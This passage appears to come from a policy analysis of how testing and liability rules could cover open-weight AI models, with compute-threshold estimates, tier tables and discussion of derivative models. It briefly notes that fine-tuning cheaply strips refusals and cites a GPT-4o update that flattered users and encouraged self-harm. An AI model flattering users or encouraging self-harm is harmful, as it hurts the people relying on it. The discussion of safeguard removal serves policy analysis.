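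China's 2023 interim measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and internal use that involve no public service. A company must file if its service, such as a chatbot, could influence public opinion, but the measures don't clearly require a developer to file before posting weights on a foreign website. The checks also focus on the content of a model's output, so passing them is weak evidence about its hacking ability.

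China's filing requirement depends on where a service's users are, not on where its model comes from. But it is a bigger obstacle for an American company, which would have to make its model comply with Chinese censorship. Because Chinese companies have to file too, the requirement is a precedent for making every developer pass a test, but not for testing only foreign ones.

### What trade law requires

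World Trade Organization rules include two duties of equal treatment. National treatment forbids a government from treating foreign products worse than similar domestic ones. Most-favoured-nation treatment forbids it from treating one member country's products worse than similar products from another country. If the US required a test of Kimi K3 but not of Ergo, an equally capable American model, China could complain under the first duty. If the US also exempted an equally capable French model, China could complain under the second.

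It is less clear how these duties apply to AI models. Governments haven't settled whether downloadable weights are goods, services or neither. If they are services, national treatment applies only in sectors where a country has accepted it. Both duties largely exclude government purchasing, so a ban on federal use would raise fewer problems than a ban on commercial use.

Equal treatment would require the US to use the same capability threshold, tests and pass mark for similar models from every country. The US could still refuse untested models, reject China's test results and keep its pass mark even if more Chinese models failed. A rule that never mentions China could violate this duty if, for example, it required extra tests of any developer without an American office, without a safety reason for the distinction.

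There are exceptions for measures that protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A separate exception lets governments protect their essential security in an "emergency in international relations". A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels can review whether such an emergency exists, but the US maintains that each government decides this for itself.

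Moonshot AI couldn't bring a WTO case, because only governments can. Even if China won one, the US could appeal to a body that has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, leaving the dispute unresolved. Retaliation is a more immediate deterrent. In its July statement, China's Ministry of Commerce promised to take "all measures necessary" against actions that substantially harmed China's interests.

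## Whom does a rule cover if it ignores both origin and licence?

A rule that treats Kimi K3 and Ergo equally, whatever their origin or licence, still needs a threshold to pick out the few models that could do serious harm. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and most are small or minor variants of others. If the threshold is in the wrong place, even a rule with no exemption for open-weight models will miss some of the most capable ones.

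### What a threshold can measure

Most existing laws use training compute to define which models they cover. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, though the relation is loose. Compute is also convenient because developers plan their computing budgets months ahead, so they know before training starts whether the rule will apply, and no test of the model is needed to determine this.

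A capability threshold uses test scores instead. Capability is much closer to what a safety rule is meant to address, but a developer may not know whether the rule applies until the model is finished, and the score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out the model's abilities.

A company's revenue and spending are a fair guide to whether it can afford auditors and paperwork, but a criminal can do as much damage with a poor company's model as with a rich one's. Revenue is also an awkward measure for open-weight developers because they give away the product that other companies sell.

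### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, bases its coverage on both compute and money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. The definition does not depend on the developer's nationality or the model's licence.

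The bill defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It then sorts these developers by their finances, including those of their affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
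| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a government-approved independent organisation |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

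The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws. That draft classed a developer as large if its previous year's revenue exceeded $500 million, according to ArcaMax. The July bill's lower revenue threshold means it can more easily cover companies that spend heavily and earn little, as many open-weight developers do. Some could still stay in the bottom tier. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in 2025, enough to meet the spending test for a large developer, but a company that publishes its models for free might take years to earn $50 million.

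The sponsors wanted the bill to cover only a few companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on "the handful of companies" at the forefront. Another supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, praised the bill for tying coverage to research and development spending so that smaller companies could avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

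Sparing small companies from audits is reasonable, but the tiers also affect who has to test. Every frontier developer must publish the results of any catastrophic risk assessment it carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A start-up that spent $900 million and trained a frontier model could apparently publish the weights with a report that listed no assessments.

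### Foreign developers and published weights

The FRONTIER Act covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Lawyers usually take "foreign commerce" to mean trade between the United States and other countries, so the bill would not cover a Chinese company whose model was available only in China. Moonshot AI, however, sells access to its models abroad and posts their weights on an American company's website. It would have trouble arguing that it stays out of American commerce, although making it comply is a separate problem.

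The bill's definition of deployment also fits open-weight releases. A developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Sharing it mainly for evaluation or further development doesn't count as deployment, so a developer could give outside testers early access without triggering those duties.

Publishing the weights of a model already offered as a service may trigger a new report. Under the bill, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model is a "substantial modification" if it requires an assessment of catastrophic risk, and releasing weights is one of the examples. If Kimi K3 were a frontier model, Moonshot AI would have had to submit one report when it launched the service and perhaps another when it published the weights. The bill handles the gap between service and download much better than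 the US review framework does.

It is unclear whether publishing weights requires a new report, because the bill's definition is circular. A new report is required if publication necessitates an assessment, but the bill doesn't say when it does. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the criteria. The simplest criterion would be to require an assessment whenever a frontier model's weights are first published, since the developer can't reverse it.

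The bill also sets a baseline for marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline therefore includes a virology textbook but not a rival's open-weight model. This would help stop the baseline from rising with every release. However, under another clause, help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anyone can already get the same help by downloading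 the rival's model.

### The November revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The clearest change concerns state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its summary listed laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but he had not formally joined the new version.

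Under the July bill, a state that thought 10²⁶ operations was too high might not have been able to impose similar duties on developers below that threshold, so the federal rule could have exempted them nationwide. Under the revised bill, a state could set a lower threshold or use a different measure. The thresholds discussed here come from the July text, and the revision may set others.

### Counting the operations

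A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute in a training run:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model they are a small fraction of the total. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations.

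Training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 600 billion operations per token, or six per parameter. The model would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, after about 17 trillion tokens, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 167 trillion. Developers have trained several large models on 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, so a model of this size would probably exceed the EU's threshold and fall well short of the American one.

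The table applies the formula to real models. Its inputs are the developers' published figures, except for Kimi K3.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss universities, with partners | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large (2026) | Arcee AI, a US open-weight start-up | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
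| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | 90 billion (assumed) | 50 trillion (assumed) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The Kimi K3 row is a guess. Kimi K2 used about 3% of its trillion parameters for each token, and the same share of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion would be about 90 billion. The 50 trillion tokens allow for roughly three times as much text as Kimi K2 had. If Moonshot AI used much more reinforcement learning than before, the total could be considerably higher, but this extra training would need almost three times as many operations as the original run to take Kimi K3 past 10²⁶. It is probably below the FRONTIER Act's threshold and above the EU's. (Someone who put the full 2.8 trillion parameters into the formula would get 8.4 × 10²⁶ and reach the opposite conclusion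 about the American bill.)

None of the five models reaches 10²⁶ on these estimates. The consequences differ by developer:

- **A university laboratory** would be outside the bill. Many universities bring in far more than $50 million over three years, but they don't train models of this size, and very few could spend $1 billion on AI.
- **A US open-weight start-up** such as Arcee AI would also be outside. Trinity Large would need about 75 times as much compute to become a frontier model.
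- **Moonshot AI** is probably outside for now. If a later model crossed the line, it would become at least a frontier developer, and its revenue and spending would decide whether it was a large one.
- **Meta** is probably a very large developer. Llama 3.1 isn't a frontier model, but Meta has to have trained or started only one such model to be covered, and its budget makes that likely. It easily meets both financial tests for the top tier.

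Even for Meta, the duties apply only to its frontier models. If Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it could publish the weights without filing a report, however capable the model was.

### Capable models below the threshold

In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. If it used about as much compute as Kimi K3 is estimated to have used, it falls well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and Moonshot AI would have no obligations to the US government under the bill when publishing the model's weights. The government couldn't use the bill's emergency orders either, because they apply only to frontier models.

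The table also shows that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is far less capable than Kimi K3, though it probably took more operations to train. Better data and training methods let a developer get more from each operation. Distillation also lets a developer benefit from the compute behind another model without necessarily having to count it. The formula also excludes the compute a model uses when it works on a problem for longer after release.

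The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The idea is sensible, but a regulator would have to prove the distillation, which could be hard, judging by the argument over Kimi K3.

The gap will probably widen. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation models with a tenth of the compute in about 27 months, or by early 2029. The July FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to take such advances into account when reviewing the threshold at least every two years. But the Under Secretary may only raise the threshold, even if dangerous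 models come to need less compute. The bill's drafters seem to have worried about covering too many developers as computing got cheaper.

Congress could start with a lower threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ would probably include Kimi K3, but also Llama 3.1, which poses little extra risk now that anyone can download much stronger models. Each further reduction would bring in more obsolete and harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

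### State laws and the newer federal bills

The state laws have much the same gap, because the FRONTIER Act took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California's.

| Rule | Model threshold | Who has the heavier duties | Can the threshold fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Yes, if the legislature changes it; a state department reviews the definitions every year |
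| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Originally, those that had spent over $100 million on computing; after amendment, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, if the legislature changes it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large and very large developers | Not by regulation |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision about the model's capabilities | Developers of any model with systemic risk | Yes, by a Commission act |

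New York's amendment shows how much the choice of financial measure matters to open-weight developers. A company could easily spend $100 million on computing for models that it gives away, while bringing in far less than $500 million in revenue. That company would have had the heavier duties under the original test, but doesn't under the amended one. The June 2025 version also excluded accredited universities doing academic research, which is safe as long as universities can't afford the most dangerous models.

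Illinois has passed a frontier law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish such frameworks. Neither the laws nor this consensus establishes a common safety test. Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't set a score that its model must stay below.

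Two newer federal bills go further. The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies used them internally or released them. An evaluator could therefore examine an open-weight model while the developer still had the only copy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require government approval before an advanced model is released and leave the testing to independent organisations.

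Either bill's effect on open-weight developers depends on what counts as a "frontier" or "advanced" model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the SAFE AI Act is meant to be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and to adapt as the technology changes, but gives no numerical threshold. If the bill set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, its evaluators would probably have no authority over Kimi K3, however strict their standards were. Under a capability threshold, Kimi K3 would be an obvious candidate for coverage.

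Stricter duties also give developers more reason to stay below the compute threshold. Few companies would redesign a model to avoid publishing a report, but a developer that expected to wait months for government approval might well stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and improve the model in ways that don't count toward the threshold.

### Thresholds based on capability

A capability threshold would close most of this gap. Anthropic's July statement asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, and the US review framework already selects closed models by their hacking ability. Under either approach, the number of operations Moonshot AI had used wouldn't matter.

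Published weights make such a threshold easier to check. An evaluator can download Kimi K3 and measure what it can do. The evaluator can also find the number of active parameters from the files, but not how many tokens Moonshot AI trained the model on or how much reinforcement learning it did. A regulator would have to rely on the developer for those numbers, and a developer abroad might not provide them. To test a model before release, the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation whichever threshold the rule uses.

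The difficulty is that somebody has to test a model to learn whether it needs a full evaluation. A rule could address this by requiring a cheap screening test for a broad group of models and a full evaluation only for those that score highly. Suppose every developer of a model above 10²⁴ operations had to run the screen. All five models in the compute table would be included, but the university laboratory and the small start-up would probably have nothing more to do. At the prices AISI reported, ten full-length attempts on one of its cyber ranges would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Staff and equipment would cost more than that, and a biology screen would be a separate expense, but the total would still be a small part of the cost of training.

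The developer should remove a model's refusals before screening it. Alder, the invented model from the earlier example, scored 8% on a biology test as published and 52% after the evaluator modified it. If the rule sends any model above 40% for a full evaluation, Alder would avoid one if its developer screened the published version. Removing refusals is fairly cheap, and the more expensive attempts to increase the model's abilities should wait for the full evaluation. The 40% threshold decides only whether the rule covers Alder. Whether Alder may be released still depends on the 60% limit.

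A developer that wants to avoid the full evaluation also has a reason to run the screen badly. It could give the model too little time, choose poor tools or report only the model's worst attempt. Government evaluators could repeat some of the screens without warning and check an open-weight model again after release.

The benchmark for the US review is classified, so a company can't score its own model and has to ask officials whether the review covers it. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to do badly on the test, but a small developer may not know whether the review applies until its model is nearly ready. Officials could publish an easier version of the benchmark for screening and keep the final test secret.

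Legislators would also have to choose between a fixed ability threshold and one that moves with the best models. A rule for models within six months of the leaders would cover a similar number of developers each year. But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor has released a better one, and the open-weight models that AISI tested would move in and out of the rule's scope depending on how quickly closed models improved. A fixed threshold would keep covering dangerous models as they became common, but it would also cover more developers every year, and officials would eventually have to decide whether testing another model of the same ability was still worth the cost.

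The EU has a workable compromise. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. In most cases developers can use the threshold to plan, and a dangerous model trained with less compute isn't automatically exempt. But officials have to notice such a model, preferably before its developer publishes the weights, and a screening test would help them do that.

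Broad coverage alone doesn't make a rule strong. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Closed-model companies can gain from a rule that covers their open-weight competitors but requires little of anyone, so the duties in an industry proposal deserve as close a reading as its threshold.

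Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for the industry. Such a body could update its tests and thresholds every few months, which Congress can't do. The American brokerage industry has a self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, but it works largely because federal law makes most brokers join and a government agency supervises its rules. A developer such as Moonshot AI could stay out of a voluntary body. If membership were compulsory, open-weight developers would want a say in the thresholds, since the companies with the most money and staff to contribute would mainly be their closed-model competitors.

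## Which duties can an open-weight developer carry out, and at what cost?

Most of the duties on developers who meet a rule's thresholds were written with closed models in mind. Developers can finish some of these duties, such as testing, before releasing the weights. Others assume that the developer can still see and control the model a year after release. Slater doesn't think open developers should be exempt, but he argues that each duty should match what a party knows and controls. An open-weight developer loses much of that knowledge and control when it releases the weights.

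### Duties before and after publication

| Duty | Before release | Once copies are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the model as published and after a realistic attack | Retest when attack methods improve |
| Documentation | Report abilities, test results and known faults | Publish updates and warnings |
| Outside audit | Have someone check the tests, the security and the release decision | Have someone check later conduct and the next model |
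| Monitoring use | Watch customers during a preview | Watch only its own service, and look for dangerous derivative models on public sites |
| Correcting faults | Retrain the model | Offer a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | Delay or cancel the release | Take down the official files and close its own service |
| Securing weights | Prevent theft until testing is finished | Help users check that a file is genuine, and protect unreleased models |

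The first three duties are nearly the same for open-weight and closed models, but the others become much weaker once an open-weight model is published. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and honest companies may well use them, but anyone running the model can switch them off.

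A law that required developers to monitor every use of a model, or to be able to shut down every copy, would therefore ban open-weight releases without mentioning them. If legislators want such a ban, they should state it explicitly.

Once the weights are published, reporting duties are easier to carry out than some other duties. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. An open-weight developer may first learn of an incident from a newspaper, but the deadline runs from when it learns of the incident.

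Repeated audits are a harder case. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes outside audits twice a year in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, plus extra ones whenever CAISI's director asked. A Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed would have required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, Axios reports. A developer can fix a closed model that fails its second test, but can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A failed test of an open-weight model can still warn defenders and should influence the developer's next release. Most of the money for testing an open-weight model should therefore be spent on the test before release.

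### Who answers for a derivative model?

California's legislature tried to settle this question in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). An early version exempted anyone who adapted an existing model, and *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that all the requirements fell on the original developer instead. The bill also told developers to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", as Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* describes, but developers who had published their weights could do neither.

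Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty in the final version of SB 1047 so that it applied only to copies the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model became responsible for the result. Below either threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The blogger thezvi notes in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers' safety plans had to address derivative models and explain how they dealt with later modifications.

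Critics thought the remaining duty would still end open releases. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill made developers liable for other people's harmful modifications without telling them which safeguards would be enough. The final bill required reasonable care, so a developer would not have been liable simply because someone misused its model. The complaint about unclear safeguards is stronger, because it is hard to know what care is reasonable when fine-tuning can remove almost any safeguard.

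Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. California's later law, SB 53, relies mainly on transparency.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the model is one with systemic risk, in which case they include safety testing. If the modifier can't find out how much compute was used to train the original, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

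Moonshot AI hasn't published Kimi K3's training compute, so someone modifying it would probably use that second threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If Kimi K3 has 90 billion active parameters, as estimated earlier, they would reach the threshold by retraining it on about 6 trillion tokens. Someone who retrained it on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals would use roughly one sixty-thousandth of that compute and would not become a provider.

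Large commercial projects can exceed the EU's threshold. Anysphere said that only about a quarter of the compute behind its coding model Composer 2 had gone into the Moonshot AI base. Its own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original, or about nine times the threshold. The EU's rule works well for identifying companies that have built substantially new models, but it misses people who remove safeguards, because doing so takes so little compute.

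Making the original developer answer for every derivative model would be a poor way to fill this gap. Martin Ebers, a law professor, criticises New York's RAISE Act for concentrating liability on original developers, who can do little to predict or prevent what others do. He would prefer to place duties on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Before release, that is often the original developer, which has the only copy of the model and can test what an attacker could do with a realistic budget. Once someone has trained the model on a private collection of hacking tools, that person is much better placed than the developer to prevent harm.

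Alder is the invented model that passed its biology test but went over the limit after someone found a better way to train it. Under a duty of reasonable care, its developer has a good defence, because it tested for the attacks that were realistic at the time. The developer should have no defence if it had tested only the published version, with its refusals intact.

Strict liability would remove that defence. The *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm that their models cause, whether or not they were careless. All the frontier developers in a model's chain of development would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a fine-tuned model causes $2 billion of damage, and a court finds its original developer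 10% responsible and the company that fine-tuned it 90%. If the fine-tuning company is bankrupt, the original developer could owe the whole $2 billion. This would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but it would also make insurance very expensive for a start-up, and insurers might refuse to sell it.

The same organisation's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) defines a "substantial alteration" as a material change made by someone other than the developer. Product liability law often shifts responsibility away from the original manufacturer after such a change. For open-weight models, the definition needs an exception for changes that are cheap and predictable. Otherwise a developer could publish a dangerous model with weak safeguards, wait for someone to remove them, and disclaim responsibility for the result.

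Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist and a company could again have different duties for similar models.

The SAFE AI Act has revived the American debate. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and critics objected that it would hold developers liable for versions that other people later fine-tuned, which is very different from penalizing developers for skipping a required test. The sponsors' public description, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, includes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.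 It neither supports the critics' reading nor rules it out.

The criticism would be right if the draft treated a fine-tuned version as the original developer's model and required that developer to keep it safe after release, but not if the developer only had to assess likely modifications beforehand. Legislators could settle this by stating that the original developer's duties cover changes a competent attacker could foreseeably make within a set budget, and that anyone who makes changes beyond that limit takes on the duties for the new model.

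### What testing and audits cost

There is no good public figure for the full cost of testing an open-weight model before release, or for the cost of an outside audit of its developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, partly explains this gap by noting that the proposals depend on evaluations and audits for which methods don't exist yet.

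Costs are known for some parts of testing, such as $85 or less for one attempt on an AISI range and about $4,400 for removing a Z.ai model's refusals. Neither figure includes the salaries of biology or cybersecurity specialists, which may well exceed the cost of computing in all but the largest tests. OpenAI didn't publish the cost of its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

For a rough comparison using invented numbers, suppose a developer spends $2 million on modifying and testing a model, as in the Alder example, and $1 million on an outside audit. The budgets in the table are real but cover different things. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit laboratory behind OLMo, received $152 million over five years from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation for open models. Arcee AI's figure is its spending on its Trinity models, and Meta's is its capital spending in 2025.

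| Developer | Budget | $3 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI | About $30 million a year | 10% |
| Arcee AI | About $20 million | 15% |
| Meta | About $72 billion | 0.004% |

Arcee AI's models are far below the American compute threshold, so it wouldn't have to pay this today. But the table shows why a fixed cost matters so much to a small developer. If the true figure were $300,000, it would be 1.5% of what Arcee AI spent. At $10 million it would be half, though still a very small expense for Meta.

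According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the June federal draft authorised penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. Under the federal draft, a month-long violation could cost up to $30 million, more than Arcee AI spent on its Trinity models.

The evidence on delay is somewhat better. Examples so far range from the week it took CAISI and AISI to produce partial cyber results on Kimi K3 to the 30 days the US review framework allows. Good evidence on biology takes longer. A trial with 153 participants, which compared novices doing laboratory work with and without AI help, ran from June to August 2025. Developers are unlikely to wait that long for every release, so a rule would have to use quicker tests and save such trials for models near the limit.

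Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, warns about delay and compliance costs but doesn't estimate either for AI. His comparison with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years, isn't very informative because evaluators have produced useful results on AI models within weeks. His point that product cycles often last only months is stronger. If a start-up's model is competitive for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that time. The loss is smaller if the developer can sell access to a limited preview during the tests.

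Castro also worries that officials could hold up a release for political reasons. Such a delay could last much longer than any test, and a small company would have less money to survive it. A fixed deadline for the government's decision and a pass mark published in advance would help.

### Do testing rules entrench the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape a rule to serve their own interests. Axios reports that critics including David Sacks, the White House adviser and venture capitalist, think greater scrutiny of open-weight models could have this effect by making it harder for competitors to release them. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that the large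 American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

The accusers also have commercial interests. Many of the first 25 signatories of the July 2026 open letter benefit when open-weight models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Dell sells servers, Hugging Face hosts the files, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of these signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but that description doesn't quite fit Meta, which was selling access to Muse Spark, or Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models.

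The two sides also do not divide neatly by business model. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had made the news. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, among the signatories.

Microsoft and the letter's other signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and save the most capable models for difficult problems. Customers also keep their data and the improvements they make, and a supplier can't lock them in. The signatories expect competition to spread from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications.

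This is a strong argument against banning open-weight models, but much weaker against testing the most capable of them. A university loses very little if it receives a model a month later. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition". A testing rule could fit that description if it was so expensive that start-ups stopped publishing weights.

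Another difficulty, which the letter doesn't discuss, is that a developer earns little from its own model when anyone can host it, because hosts compete on price. Customers benefit, but the developer has less money for tests and audits. Moonshot AI and Mistral have tried to keep some hosting income through their licences. A start-up that uses the MIT licence can't do this, so the developers with the most permissive licences may find a testing rule hardest to afford.

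Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that testing should depend on capability and that smaller developers should be exempt. Mishcon de Reya call this the right structure, but note that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team, and that laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Anthropic's answer is correct for most small developers. For example, a company that fine-tunes a modest model for accountants would have nothing to test under any sensible threshold.

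Suppose a start-up with 30 employees and $50 million in funding uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that is as good at hacking as the best open-weight models, and plans to publish the weights. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt the company, and so would an exemption based on revenue. Either would spare it the cost of testing but leave a dangerous model untested. A pure capability threshold would cover the model, but the start-up would pay about as much as Meta for the same test. Exempting small developers and testing all dangerous models are both reasonable aims, but a rule can't do both in this case.

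A compute threshold can also unintentionally cover a small company. SB 53's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. If someone published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a start-up that fine-tuned it slightly could arguably become a frontier developer. It would then have to produce a transparency report because, according to Wharton, this duty isn't limited to large companies. California could avoid this by counting only the compute each developer adds, with a separate rule for modifications that make a model more dangerous.

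The charge of regulatory capture is therefore partly right about costs, whatever Anthropic's motives. But Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit a simple plan to burden competitors. In Massachusetts it supported a stricter bill than OpenAI did, with regular tests that would have applied to its own models. In Congress it has circulated a draft that Hashim considers too weak. Weak duties do little to keep rivals out, though a company can also capture a rule by making it easy to satisfy.

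The better solution is for the start-up to test its model and have someone else pay most of the bill. CAISI could do the testing at public expense, as it did for Kimi K3, or every covered developer could pay into a common fund in proportion to its revenue. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, mainly because safety claims now rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose.

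Shared funding would deal with both the cost to small developers and the evaluators' dependence on their customers. Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators directly, provided that the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report. But an evaluator with three or four large customers would still depend on keeping them, and would have less to lose by displeasing a start-up that publishes one model a year.

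## How can a testing rule bind a developer before release, including one abroad?

An evaluator's findings can influence a release only if the developer has to wait for them. Before publication, one company has the only copies of the weights, and a court can order it to wait. Once the weights are public, officials would need the cooperation of everyone who has downloaded them. Legislators have therefore proposed several ways to act before release.

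### Reports, waiting periods and approval

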